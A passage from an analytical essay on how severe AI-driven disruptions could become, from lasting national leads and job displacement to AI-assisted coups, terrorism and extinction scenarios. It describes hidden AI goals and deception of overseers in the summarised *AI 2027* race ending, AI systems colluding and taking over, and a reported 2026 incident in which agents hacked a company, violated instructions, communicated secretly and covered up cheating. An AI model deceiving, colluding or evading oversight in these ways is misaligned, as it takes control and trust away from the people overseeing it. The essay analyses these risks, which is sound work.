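To recover from a shift of power between states, a country that has fallen behind needs chips, electricity, skilled people, and either its own models or a supplier that cannot dictate its policies. It can recover without regaining its old rank. Britain, for example, lost its empire and naval supremacy but kept a good deal of control over its own affairs.

The main obstacle is that an early lead may grow by itself. According to RAND, which has simulated the process, this could happen because leading AI speeds up further AI research, or because widespread use brings in money for more investment. Suppose that capability doubles every year and the leader is one year ahead, so its systems are twice as capable. If AI then cuts the leader's doubling time to six months while the follower still needs a year, the leader will be 16 times as capable as the follower after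 three years. The follower would need four more years to reach the level the leader has at that point.

These figures are invented, and the result changes completely if the follower can copy the leader. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that a "fast follower" might get most of the benefits, though a follower without enough computing power might still be unable to catch up. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so confident claims that the first country to reach AGI will dominate forever deserve considerable doubt.

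Governments may act on the belief that a lead in AI is permanent before anyone has shown that it is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An unproven belief can therefore weaken the checks on government inside a country.

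In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose almost the opposite. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster and keeping as many long-term options open as possible, whatever course AGI takes. This fits the reversal test well, because a country that keeps its options open can adjust if it was wrong about who would win.

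Recovery would become impossible if the leader used its advantage to stop everyone else from developing comparable AI. In "Hyperpower", the controller of the only superintelligence does this by undermining its competitors' progress. Other countries could then never catch up, even with plenty of engineers and electricity.

### A country whose AI profits go abroad

Shifts within a country can be just as large. In its "Transformation Economy" scenario, the Government Office for Science describes a Britain where AI mainly replaces workers and foreign companies own the AI. The AI is no more capable than in the "Augmented Growth" scenario, where unemployment stays stable. But "Transformation Economy" scores 1 instead of 3 for access to the leading systems, 4 instead of 2 for worker displacement, and 1 instead of 5 for global cooperation.

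Two American companies supply the AI systems most people use. From 2029, AI can do most jobs a person could do remotely, and it costs much less than an employee. Large firms find they can operate with very few staff. Hiring of beginners collapses in many sectors, while experienced experts remain in demand. Unemployment reaches recession levels.

People who have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth Britain would otherwise have gained from AI. Much of the profit goes abroad because British firms own little of the technology. The government collects less income tax while paying more in benefits. Large protests take place, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics.

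The effect on public finances depends on who keeps the savings. At 2025–26 rates, a British worker on £40,000 a year and their employer together pay about £12,900 in income tax and National Insurance, and the job costs the employer £45,250. If an AI service does the same work for £10,000, the employer saves £35,250. Corporation tax at 25% on that saving would be about £8,800, so the Treasury would lose about £4,100. But if the supplier has little competition and can charge £40,000, the employer saves only £5,250, the tax on that is about £1,300, and the Treasury loses about £11,600. These figures assume the supplier pays no tax in Britain and leave out any benefits paid to the worker.

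Control over policy also moves abroad. Many countries outside the United States and China depend on foreign AI for productivity and defence, and in some cases they can use the best systems only if they stay on good terms with the supplier's government. The Government Office for Science adds that the United States might nationalise its leading AI companies in the 2030s and restrict access further.

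It is harder to say whether this is a moderate disruption, because the British government does nothing in the story, so we can't tell whether ordinary means would be enough. Britain might, for example, tax AI use or support European competitors. If the two American companies or their government could block such measures by threatening to withdraw access, the disruption would clearly be moderate.

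Over time, displaced workers find jobs in care, hospitality and construction, and unemployment may stabilise. However, these jobs pay much less, and the country could divide into a small group that owns assets or has scarce skills and a majority in insecure, low-paid work.

Recovery would require a way to share income that did not depend mainly on wages. A government could tax profits where customers live, or buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to citizens. It would need international agreements to stop companies from moving their profits, and enough suppliers to withstand a dispute with any one of them. These measures are difficult but have some precedent. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, although it had the advantage of owning the oil.

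Such a recovery would become impossible if most people lost the power to demand it. Workers have historically had bargaining power because they could strike and because governments needed their taxes. If the economy hardly needed their labour, they would have very little to bargain with except their votes.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

A small group might also use AI to take away those votes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who argued in 2025 that AI could let a few people seize a government because they would no longer need the cooperation of many others. This differs from "The AGI Coup", in which AI systems take power for themselves.

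The leader of an ordinary coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the electricity and communications running, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI could replace 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five cooperate would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real people watch each other before they decide, so their choices are not independent, but the example shows why needing fewer helpers matters.

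AI could also help rulers keep power once they have it. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AI lets governments watch their citizens closely and suppress dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. Pavel and colleagues add that it might solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which frightened subordinates tell a ruler only what he wants to hear. An AI adviser could report bad news because it would have no career to protect.

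The group could come from a company or a government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think whoever controls the first superintelligence will probably end up controlling both, so they want safeguards against capture by a chief executive and his allies, a political or military leader, or a single country.

#### Objections

A human coup that relies on AI can work only if the AI obeys the plotters. Pavel and colleagues describe AI advisers as inherently loyal and presumably truthful in "Authoritarian Advantage", but assume in "The AGI Coup" that the systems pursue their own goals and collude, and both cannot be true of the same systems. If AI is hard to control, the plotters might lose power to it, which would be worse for everyone. The danger of a human coup is therefore greatest if researchers work out how to control AI but governments fail to resolve who controls it.

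The plotters would also need physical force, and a coup without soldiers would require large numbers of autonomous weapons. The Government Office for Science expects the automation of physical work to lag behind that of office work, even in its fastest scenario. Armed forces would probably need years to replace most of their soldiers, and legislators could see it happening. But the plotters might not need to replace soldiers if they could deceive them, or if they controlled communications well enough that each unit believed the others had already agreed to take part.

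Opponents would have AI too. Courts, newspapers and rival companies could use it to detect secret preparations, and a president whose systems were no better than everyone else's would gain little from them. This objection is strong when several developers have similar systems, but much weaker in "The New '90s", where one government directly controls the best AI.

Some of the proposed remedies could also make the problem worse. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest bringing AI companies under democratic state control before they create superintelligence, so that the companies cannot take over the government. Yet they also warn that existing checks might not stop a faction inside the government from taking it over, particularly if that faction controlled the armed forces. They therefore propose placing the most powerful AI under an international body that includes rival military powers, each able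 to retaliate if another tried to seize it. That would be a real check, but the United States and China would probably not accept it without a severe shock. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also concede that a small international faction might capture the body.

The argument seems sound as a warning about the concentration of power. It is less convincing as a prediction of a sudden coup, because it depends heavily on weapons that armies have not yet bought and on AI that nobody yet knows how to make reliably obedient. A more plausible route might be for an elected leader to gradually replace officials with AI systems that follow every order.

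To recover, people would need a way to force the group out, such as soldiers who refuse orders, a general strike, or a quarrel among the rulers. AI would weaken the first two most directly. If the group also had no foreign rivals and no internal divisions, its rule might become permanent, which would make the disruption hard.

### An attack too large for normal recovery

An attack can cause a moderate disruption without moving power to anyone. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" in which they imagined that a major terrorist attack using AI had already happened and worked out what probably caused it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the group wanted to help prevent such an attack, or at least prepare for a better-informed debate after one.

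The group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, much like California's SB 53. This threshold is far below the level of a moderate disruption. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, about 60 times the threshold, but existing institutions absorbed the damage, leaving aside the wars that followed. American airports reopened within days and the stock exchanges within a week.

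Casper names biological, chemical and cyber attacks as the main concerns of companies and government institutes. He expects a major incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it, so the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Casper considers these measures quite effective when a developer uses all of them. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer options.

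He is more certain about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks, for which there is less published research and no major incident to learn from. The leading models of 2026 have proved extremely good at finding weaknesses in software, and open models usually trail closed ones by about six months. He therefore expects an open model with similar cyber abilities by around the end of the year.

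The group concludes that it is not too late to reduce the risk, and that the outcome will depend largely on decisions AI companies and governments are making now. Casper also says that an attack above the 50-person threshold will "eventually" happen, and that the risk will be credible within a year or two, if it is not already. This is not a prediction that a moderate disruption is inevitable.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, is more sceptical. It expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results, and lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The two views are largely compatible, because CSIS describes what most groups will do most of the time, while the pre-mortem is about the rare group that does something much worse. Widespread use of AI for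 propaganda doesn't rule out that rare case, but a frightening capability in a laboratory is poor evidence that terrorists will manage to use it.

To recover from a biological attack, a country would need spare hospital capacity, rapid vaccine production and enough healthy people to keep food, water and power supplies going. To recover from a cyberattack on infrastructure, it would need clean backups, replacement equipment and staff who could run essential services by hand. Either recovery would be much easier if other countries were unharmed and willing to help.

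The frequency of attacks also matters. Casper describes the government's task as making catastrophic incidents rarer and more endurable. If a country needs six months to recover from each attack and suffers one every two years, it spends a quarter of its time recovering. If attacks of the same size come every four months, it never fully recovers. Halving either the recovery time or the number of attacks would then let it recover from each attack before the next one.

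Recovery would become impossible in practice if an attack killed or disabled so many people that nobody could run the systems the survivors depended on. It might also fail if damage spread to every country at once, because there would be no outside source of medicine, equipment or food. If the attackers used an open-weight model, recovery would be harder, because even after they were caught, governments would have to fix the weaknesses it exploited while other people still had copies.

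## Hard disruption, which cannot be reversed

A hard disruption could end in human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, permanent rule by AI systems, or permanent despotism by people who use AI. Only extinction is irreversible by definition, because in the other three cases people would still be alive and might one day recover.

### The four end states

Sienicki and Sienicki count humanity as extinct only when every member of *Homo sapiens* has died. A disaster that left its survivors unable to have children would not be enough, because they would still have several decades to find a medical remedy. An AI system might later recreate people from stored genetic data, but no human would have any say in that.

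Collapse is the type of hard disruption least certain to be permanent. Survivors might struggle to rebuild because much of the easily accessible coal and oil is already gone and few people would know how to make antibiotics or computer chips. But they would also have libraries and the refined metal in ruined cities, and they could take thousands of years to rebuild.

In "Cascading Collapse", one of Martin's stories, hackers attack a country's financial system with an adaptive computer virus. It spreads through interconnected AI services around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Experts slowly rebuild, so this is a moderate disruption. It would become a hard disruption if something kept preventing recovery, such as autonomous weapons that attacked any settlement large enough to support industry.

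AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a common argument for how AI systems might come to rule. In this argument, people build AI agents, which pursue goals autonomously, but no one works out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. Developers make the agents highly competent, so the agents gain the power to achieve their goals and end up controlling the future at the expense of human interests.

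Losing control to AI would not necessarily be permanent. An AI ruler would have some advantages in staying in power, since software doesn't age and can keep copies of itself in many places. However, it would depend on people to run power stations and make chips until robots could do that work. Several AI systems might also fight each other, or one might build a successor with different goals. Rule by AI is therefore most likely to be permanent if one system, or a group that cooperates reliably, controls its own supply of energy and hardware.

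People might live comfortably under such a ruler. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Bostrom's 2003 warning that superintelligence could pursue a goal people find desirable and produce a "false utopia" that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. People might also end up in such a state without any takeover, through gradual disempowerment.

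Despotism by people has more precedent. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, his subordinates fell out, citizens rebelled or a foreign army invaded. AI could weaken all of these checks. A despot's systems might keep enforcing his instructions after his death, for instance, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

Martin describes several ways such a regime could spread across the world. A totalitarian state might conquer other countries with the military and economic advantages of advanced AI, or win them over through persuasion and surveillance technology. Or governments might introduce strict surveillance to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI, and then extend it to everything else. This last possibility is especially awkward because the surveillance would be necessary at first.

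Martin thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more plausible than worldwide totalitarianism, and that such an increase would be neither existential nor robust. He makes an exception for technology that changes people's values, because he finds its effects hard to analyse. Citizens who sincerely approved of the regime would not want to remove it, even if they could.

### Ninety-five scenarios in 58 works

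In autumn 2026, a systematic review called AIxrisks brought together published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), the reviewers checked 3,184 documents and kept 58, or fewer than 2%. Each of the 58 described at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a locked-in dystopia. They contained 95 scenarios, which the reviewers sorted into eight families in three groups:

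- AI takes control of the future. The families are takeover by one uncontrolled system, by several independent systems or by a coordinated group of systems, and a gradual handover of authority by people.
- A few people hold power. The families are totalitarian rule supported by AI, and growing inequality as AI displaces workers.
- AI increases people's ability to destroy. The families are dangerous inventions with fatal consequences, and automated war.

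RBC-Ukraine reports 60, 1 and 3 scenarios in these groups, which add up to 64, not 95. The second group also contains two families, and a single scenario could hardly fill both. The group figures are therefore probably wrong or incomplete, and they do not reliably show that AI takeover accounts for nearly all of the literature.

Even correct counts would not show which scenarios are likely, and the reviewers warn against reading them that way. If ten authors published variations on another author's takeover scenario, the count would rise without a takeover becoming any more likely.

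The search could also over-represent some families. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project of the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is probably the same review at an earlier stage. Its team found documents in academic databases and on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Contributors to that site have good reason to write more about uncontrolled AI than about dictators.

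The reviewers also set out the sequence of events for each family, so that experts can judge how realistic each stage is. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a co-author, says this should help people notice the early signs of danger. One scenario with clearly separated steps is more useful for this than dozens of vague ones.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is among the most detailed of these stories. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, and it has two endings. The table summarises the "race" ending, in which nearly everyone dies, and lists the main assumption behind each step.

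| Date | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | OpenBrain's AI becomes better than any human at programming | Progress does not level off first |
| September 2027 | A successor, Agent-4, surpasses human AI researchers and speeds up research about fiftyfold | Shortages of computing power for experiments do not slow it much more |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 has acquired goals its developers did not intend, and hides them | Training rewards systems that merely seem obedient |
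| October 2027 | Researchers find signs of deception, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Fear of China, which is only months behind, outweighs the evidence |
| Late 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals | Agent-4 can control its successor's goals, although people could not control Agent-4's |
| 2028 | Officials come to trust Agent-5, and robot factories multiply | Governments hand over authority, and industry grows at unprecedented speed |
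| By 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace deal and secretly agree to share power through a joint successor | They can trust each other's commitments and hide the real terms from people |
| 2030 | The joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill survivors | It no longer needs people and gains something by removing them |

The disruption becomes hard before anyone dies, because people have permanently lost control once nobody can switch off or overrule the joint successor. The biological attack only changes the end state from rule by AI to extinction, so the disruption would still be hard if the attack failed completely.

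The steps in 2027 mostly take place in data centres, where AI can work very quickly. From 2028 onwards, the AI also needs mines, factories and a lot of electricity, so progress depends much more on how fast people can build and how willing officials are to let them. The assumptions behind these later steps seem more doubtful than the claim that AI will become very good at programming.

Long sequences are also less probable than they feel. If a reader gave each of the eight assumptions an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones had held, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 60% each, it would be under 2%. These figures cover only this sequence, and AI could take over in other ways, such as without a deal with a Chinese system.

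Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a much shorter argument. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They classify the ways humanity might survive by which premise is false. AI might never become extremely powerful, because of a scientific barrier or because governments ban AI research. Or it might become extremely powerful without destroying humanity, because its goals do not conflict with human survival or because people can detect and disable dangerous systems.

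In *AI 2027*, people come closest to surviving in the last of these ways. They detect the danger in October 2027, but the committee leaves Agent-4 running. In the alternative "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to restrict Agent-4, and researchers build systems that people can control. Most people live very well, but the small committee now directs AI more powerful than any government. That outcome would avoid rule by AI but carry some risk of despotism.

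#### "Take-Off", the British counterpart

"Take-Off" is the most severe of the five scenarios from the Government Office for Science. It has the same race, hidden goals and neglect of safety as *AI 2027*, but its AI surpasses human experts about two years later than in that scenario. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs. The scenario scores high for capability and job displacement, and low for security, cooperation and access to the leading systems.

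The main difference is that "Take-Off" has no final catastrophe. In the scenario, uncontrolled AI systems pose severe risks in 2030, but it is unclear whether people could still remove them from the critical systems they partly control. If people could do so, but with heavy losses, the disruption would be moderate. The Government Office for Science also says AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention", and its scenarios assume no such intervention in Britain. "Take-Off" is therefore better evidence of what officials consider worth preparing for than of what they expect.

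The resemblance between the two stories is weak evidence that either is right, since both probably draw on much of the same research. Both assume that safety tests become less reliable as AI improves, which researchers can check. The Government Office for Science expects more capable systems to be harder to evaluate. If tests could reliably reveal hidden goals in a system like Agent-4, both stories would lose a necessary step.

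### Why killing everyone is difficult

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering. They judged that causing extinction would be immensely difficult in each case, mainly because people are numerous, adaptable and scattered across the world, but they could not rule it out.

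For nuclear war, the first obstacle is the chain of command. According to CityNews, the RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. This could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access. The second obstacle is that even a full-scale war, followed by years of cold and famine under a "nuclear winter", would probably leave some people alive, particularly in places far from the targets.

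An attacker using an engineered pathogen would face a similar problem. The RAND researchers noted that AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, though they imagined people rather than autonomous AI overseeing and carrying out an attack. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. To cause extinction, the attacker would have to reach remote islands, research stations and ships at sea, or hunt down the survivors afterwards.

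Geoengineering means deliberately changing the Earth's climate. To cause extinction this way, an AI system would have to direct the production of enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases until the planet became uninhabitable. This would leave few refuges, but it would require a large industry and a long time. People would probably notice, and they could bomb the factories or cut off their electricity.

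The RAND researchers found that, whichever route it took, an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and be able to keep operating without them. The last requirement matters because a system that killed everyone while people still maintained its data centres would soon lose power. It might kill everyone anyway if it did not value its survival or had badly misjudged the situation, but a competent system with long-term plans would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed people.

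These findings are reassuring about near-term extinction but much less so about hard disruption in general. A war or pandemic too weak to kill everyone might still cause a collapse, and an AI system would not need to be able to find the last survivors in order to rule. The requirement that extinction be an objective also seems too strict. People have unintentionally driven many species extinct by clearing their habitats, and an AI system that transformed the Earth for its own purposes could do the same to people. Geoengineering in particular might be a by-product of industry rather than a weapon.

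### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Experiments can test some parts of these routes. Many accounts of engineered pandemics assume that AI will give inexperienced people skills that only trained biologists now have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site and its collaborators, tested this assumption in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use large language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups were given the same five laboratory tasks, which represented parts of a procedure for working with viruses.

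The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this too could have been due to chance. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times, a large benefit.

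So few people completed the sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. The result is good evidence that the AI of the time did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that it gave them no help.

The trial also used the models available in the summer of 2025. Later models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, and users may have learned to ask better questions. The participants were beginners, whereas an attacker might be a trained biologist who needs help with only one difficult step. But real attackers would have to obtain materials, avoid the police and spread the pathogen, none of which the participants had to do.

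### Obstacles, and whether AI could remove them

Sceptics think most accounts of hard disruption leave out such obstacles. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that analysts should examine the pathways to catastrophe and how technologies spread in the messy real world. Its two authors have spent their careers criticising predictions of environmental doom and say they have no special expertise in AI. They expect the new risks to closely resemble old ones and to need less sweeping remedies than either side supposes.

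The computer scientist Toby Walsh applies this kind of test to five popular scenarios. They include engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation, according to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Would AI Actually Kill All Humans?*, he orders the five roughly from vaguest to most precise, and argues that this order also runs from least to most probable. His ordering makes sense if the vague scenarios are vague because nobody has found a way for them to happen, although strictly speaking a vague scenario can't be less probable than a more detailed version of itself.

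He ranks as least probable the claim that people cannot know how a superintelligence would kill them, because they would have to be superintelligent to work it out. He compares this to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war, and calls it an annoying catch-22. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to safety, has had the same difficulty. CityNews quotes him as saying that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

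The dog comparison does show that the lack of a detailed account of how an AI would defeat humanity doesn't prove that people are safe. A weak chess player can likewise be sure of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. But chess has fixed rules that both players know, and the weak player has seen grandmasters win before, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence defeat humanity. If the answer to every obstacle is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way round it, no evidence about factories, laboratories or armies could count against the claim that the AI would win.

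AI might not have to overcome the obstacles by itself, because people might remove them. Companies already want robots that can run factories, and armies want weapons that can act faster than soldiers. An AI system with hidden goals could help to build both and behave well until it no longer depended on anyone. It would not need inventions that people cannot imagine. Agent-5 does roughly this in *AI 2027*.

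This version deserves more weight because it leads to predictions that people can check by measuring how many essential services still need human staff, how many weapons can fire without human approval, and whether robots can repair the machines that make robots. Physical dependence on people is still a serious obstacle, but it would protect people much less in an economy that had automated most physical work. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the 2040s.

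Some sceptics also question the companies' motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading laboratories recruit. The arguments may well help with recruitment, but companies can benefit from a warning whether or not it is correct.

### From a harmful mechanism to a permanent end

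The sceptics and their opponents often disagree about which part of the story a piece of evidence supports. In their failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki separate evidence that AI can cause a particular kind of harm from evidence that the harm could become permanent. They break a typical catastrophe into the following stages:

1. AI does something hazardous, or people use it to do so.
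2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The damage reaches the scale of a civilisation-wide catastrophe.
6. Attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters fail.
7. The outcome is permanent.

Each transition needs its own evidence. Some transitions can happen at the same time, and a catastrophe may begin partway through the sequence. Reliably blocking one essential transition prevents that catastrophe, but not others that take a different route.

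In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents communicated secretly on message boards, violated their instructions and covered up their cheating. This is strong evidence that AI agents can act together in ways their developers have forbidden, and it makes the early steps of *AI 2027* more believable. But it provides almost no evidence about the last stages, because the agents did not control any factories or weapons, and people could investigate what they had done.

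Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of infected computers and cause billions of dollars in damage, according to CityNews. Some experts consider that far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Even if he is right, damage of that size would normally be a soft disruption, or a moderate one if essential services stayed down for too long, and it would take further steps to cause a hard one.

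*AI 2027* and the laboratory trial also concern different stages. The trial tested whether AI helps people to do something hazardous. Its result would have been just as relevant to an attack that killed ten people, and even if AI had helped a great deal, the trial would not have shown that an epidemic could overwhelm every country's attempts to contain it. RAND's study is mostly about the later stages, where geography and population size protect people even if everything else has gone wrong.

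*We made a map of the Doom Debate*, a 2026 post from a project led by Sean Herrington at the AI Safety Camp, makes a similar separation with probabilities. For each branch of a tree of scenarios, it distinguishes the chance that the scenario happens from the chance of doom if it does. Because the scenarios on each level exclude each other, their contributions add up:

total risk = (chance of scenario 1 × chance of doom in scenario 1) + (chance of scenario 2 × chance of doom in scenario 2) + …

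A serious AI-assisted cyberattack could be far more likely than an AI takeover and still pose less existential risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cyberattack has a 60% chance of happening and a 0.1% chance of leading to permanent catastrophe if it does. It then contributes 0.06% to existential risk. If a takeover has a 2% chance of happening and a 50% chance of leading to permanent catastrophe, it contributes 1%, more than 16 times as much.

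Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same caution to the claim that AI is improving faster than people's ability to control it. They write the gap between the two as

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, restrict and stop them. There is no common unit for these quantities, so the formula is only shorthand. A growing gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate, since safeguards may have had plenty of margin to begin with. A constant gap may also be dangerous if the safeguards were inadequate from the start.

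Permanent rule by AI may involve no great disaster, so recognising it requires different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone is a poor sign of danger, because an organisation that uses AI for nearly everything may still be able to replace it. A hospital or electricity company could test this by trying to run for a week without its AI systems. If it failed, and nobody knew how to restore the skills it had lost, that would be much better evidence of growing irreversibility than the number of decisions the AI had made.

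## How a milder disruption becomes a severe one

A disruption can become more severe through slow accumulation or fast escalation. In slow accumulation, harm or dependence on AI builds up over years until institutions cannot cope or people cannot take back control. In fast escalation, a crisis becomes much worse within weeks, as when a shift of power between two states leads to war. People who want to judge the severity of a slow process early need to know which changes they could still undo and how difficult or harmful it would be to undo them. The present level of harm is a poor guide to how severe a fast escalation will become, because the month before a war may be peaceful.

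### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

The argument's first premise is that these three systems broadly give people what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People therefore do most of the work and most of the buying. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has a job too.

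According to the second premise, the systems work this way partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate its citizens and not to provoke them too far. Even a dictatorship needs police who will carry out its orders. Ideas spread only through people, and ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

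Third, AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex work, but AI may eventually do that work too. This could happen even if nobody wanted the overall result, because a company that checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival that does not, and students have less reason to train for work they expect AI to do.

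Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes and tend to depend less on their citizens. The evidence is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Both examples suggest that deliberate control can survive after the economic need for people has gone. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and nobody has seen what happens when a government needs hardly any of its citizens.

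The fourth premise is that AI will act on harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Social media companies already test which content keeps users watching, and AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster.

Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people still have an income. But the problem has moved from the economy to the state, because people now depend on the government's payments and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

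If all three systems drift away from human interests together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose output grows tenfold while the share that people spend falls from 70% to 10%. Their spending rises by 43%, but the other 90% of output goes to other uses. If their share fell to 5% instead, they would spend 29% less than before, and they might also have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

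The argument is most convincing about the pressure to hand work and decisions to AI. It is weaker on why the loss would be worldwide and permanent, which would make the disruption hard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes part of the missing step. As AI takes over essential infrastructure, people lose the skills to run it themselves, so switching the AI off becomes more and more damaging. A society might still decide to accept the damage and switch it off.

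If the argument is right, the problem would be slow to appear in ordinary statistics, because growth, crime rates and public services might all improve. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much elections and other democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The last is the most useful for judging severity and probably the hardest to measure.

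### One decisive event or many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophe. In the conventional, decisive view, a superintelligent AI suddenly causes an existential catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms add up until they cross a critical threshold. Researchers usually treat these harms as matters of ethics or social policy instead of existential risk.

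According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, declining trust, economic trouble and rights violations. These slowly weaken society until another event triggers an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* ends differently, with institutions that may work very efficiently but no longer for people.

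If a society collapses after a power cut that it would have survived ten years earlier, the power cut explains only part of the catastrophe. A threshold based on single incidents, like the one in SB 53, might not cover any of the changes that made the society fragile.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make each other much worse, and the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system seeks resources without limit, so his route to catastrophe does not begin with a superintelligent machine.

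He identifies four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with the next:

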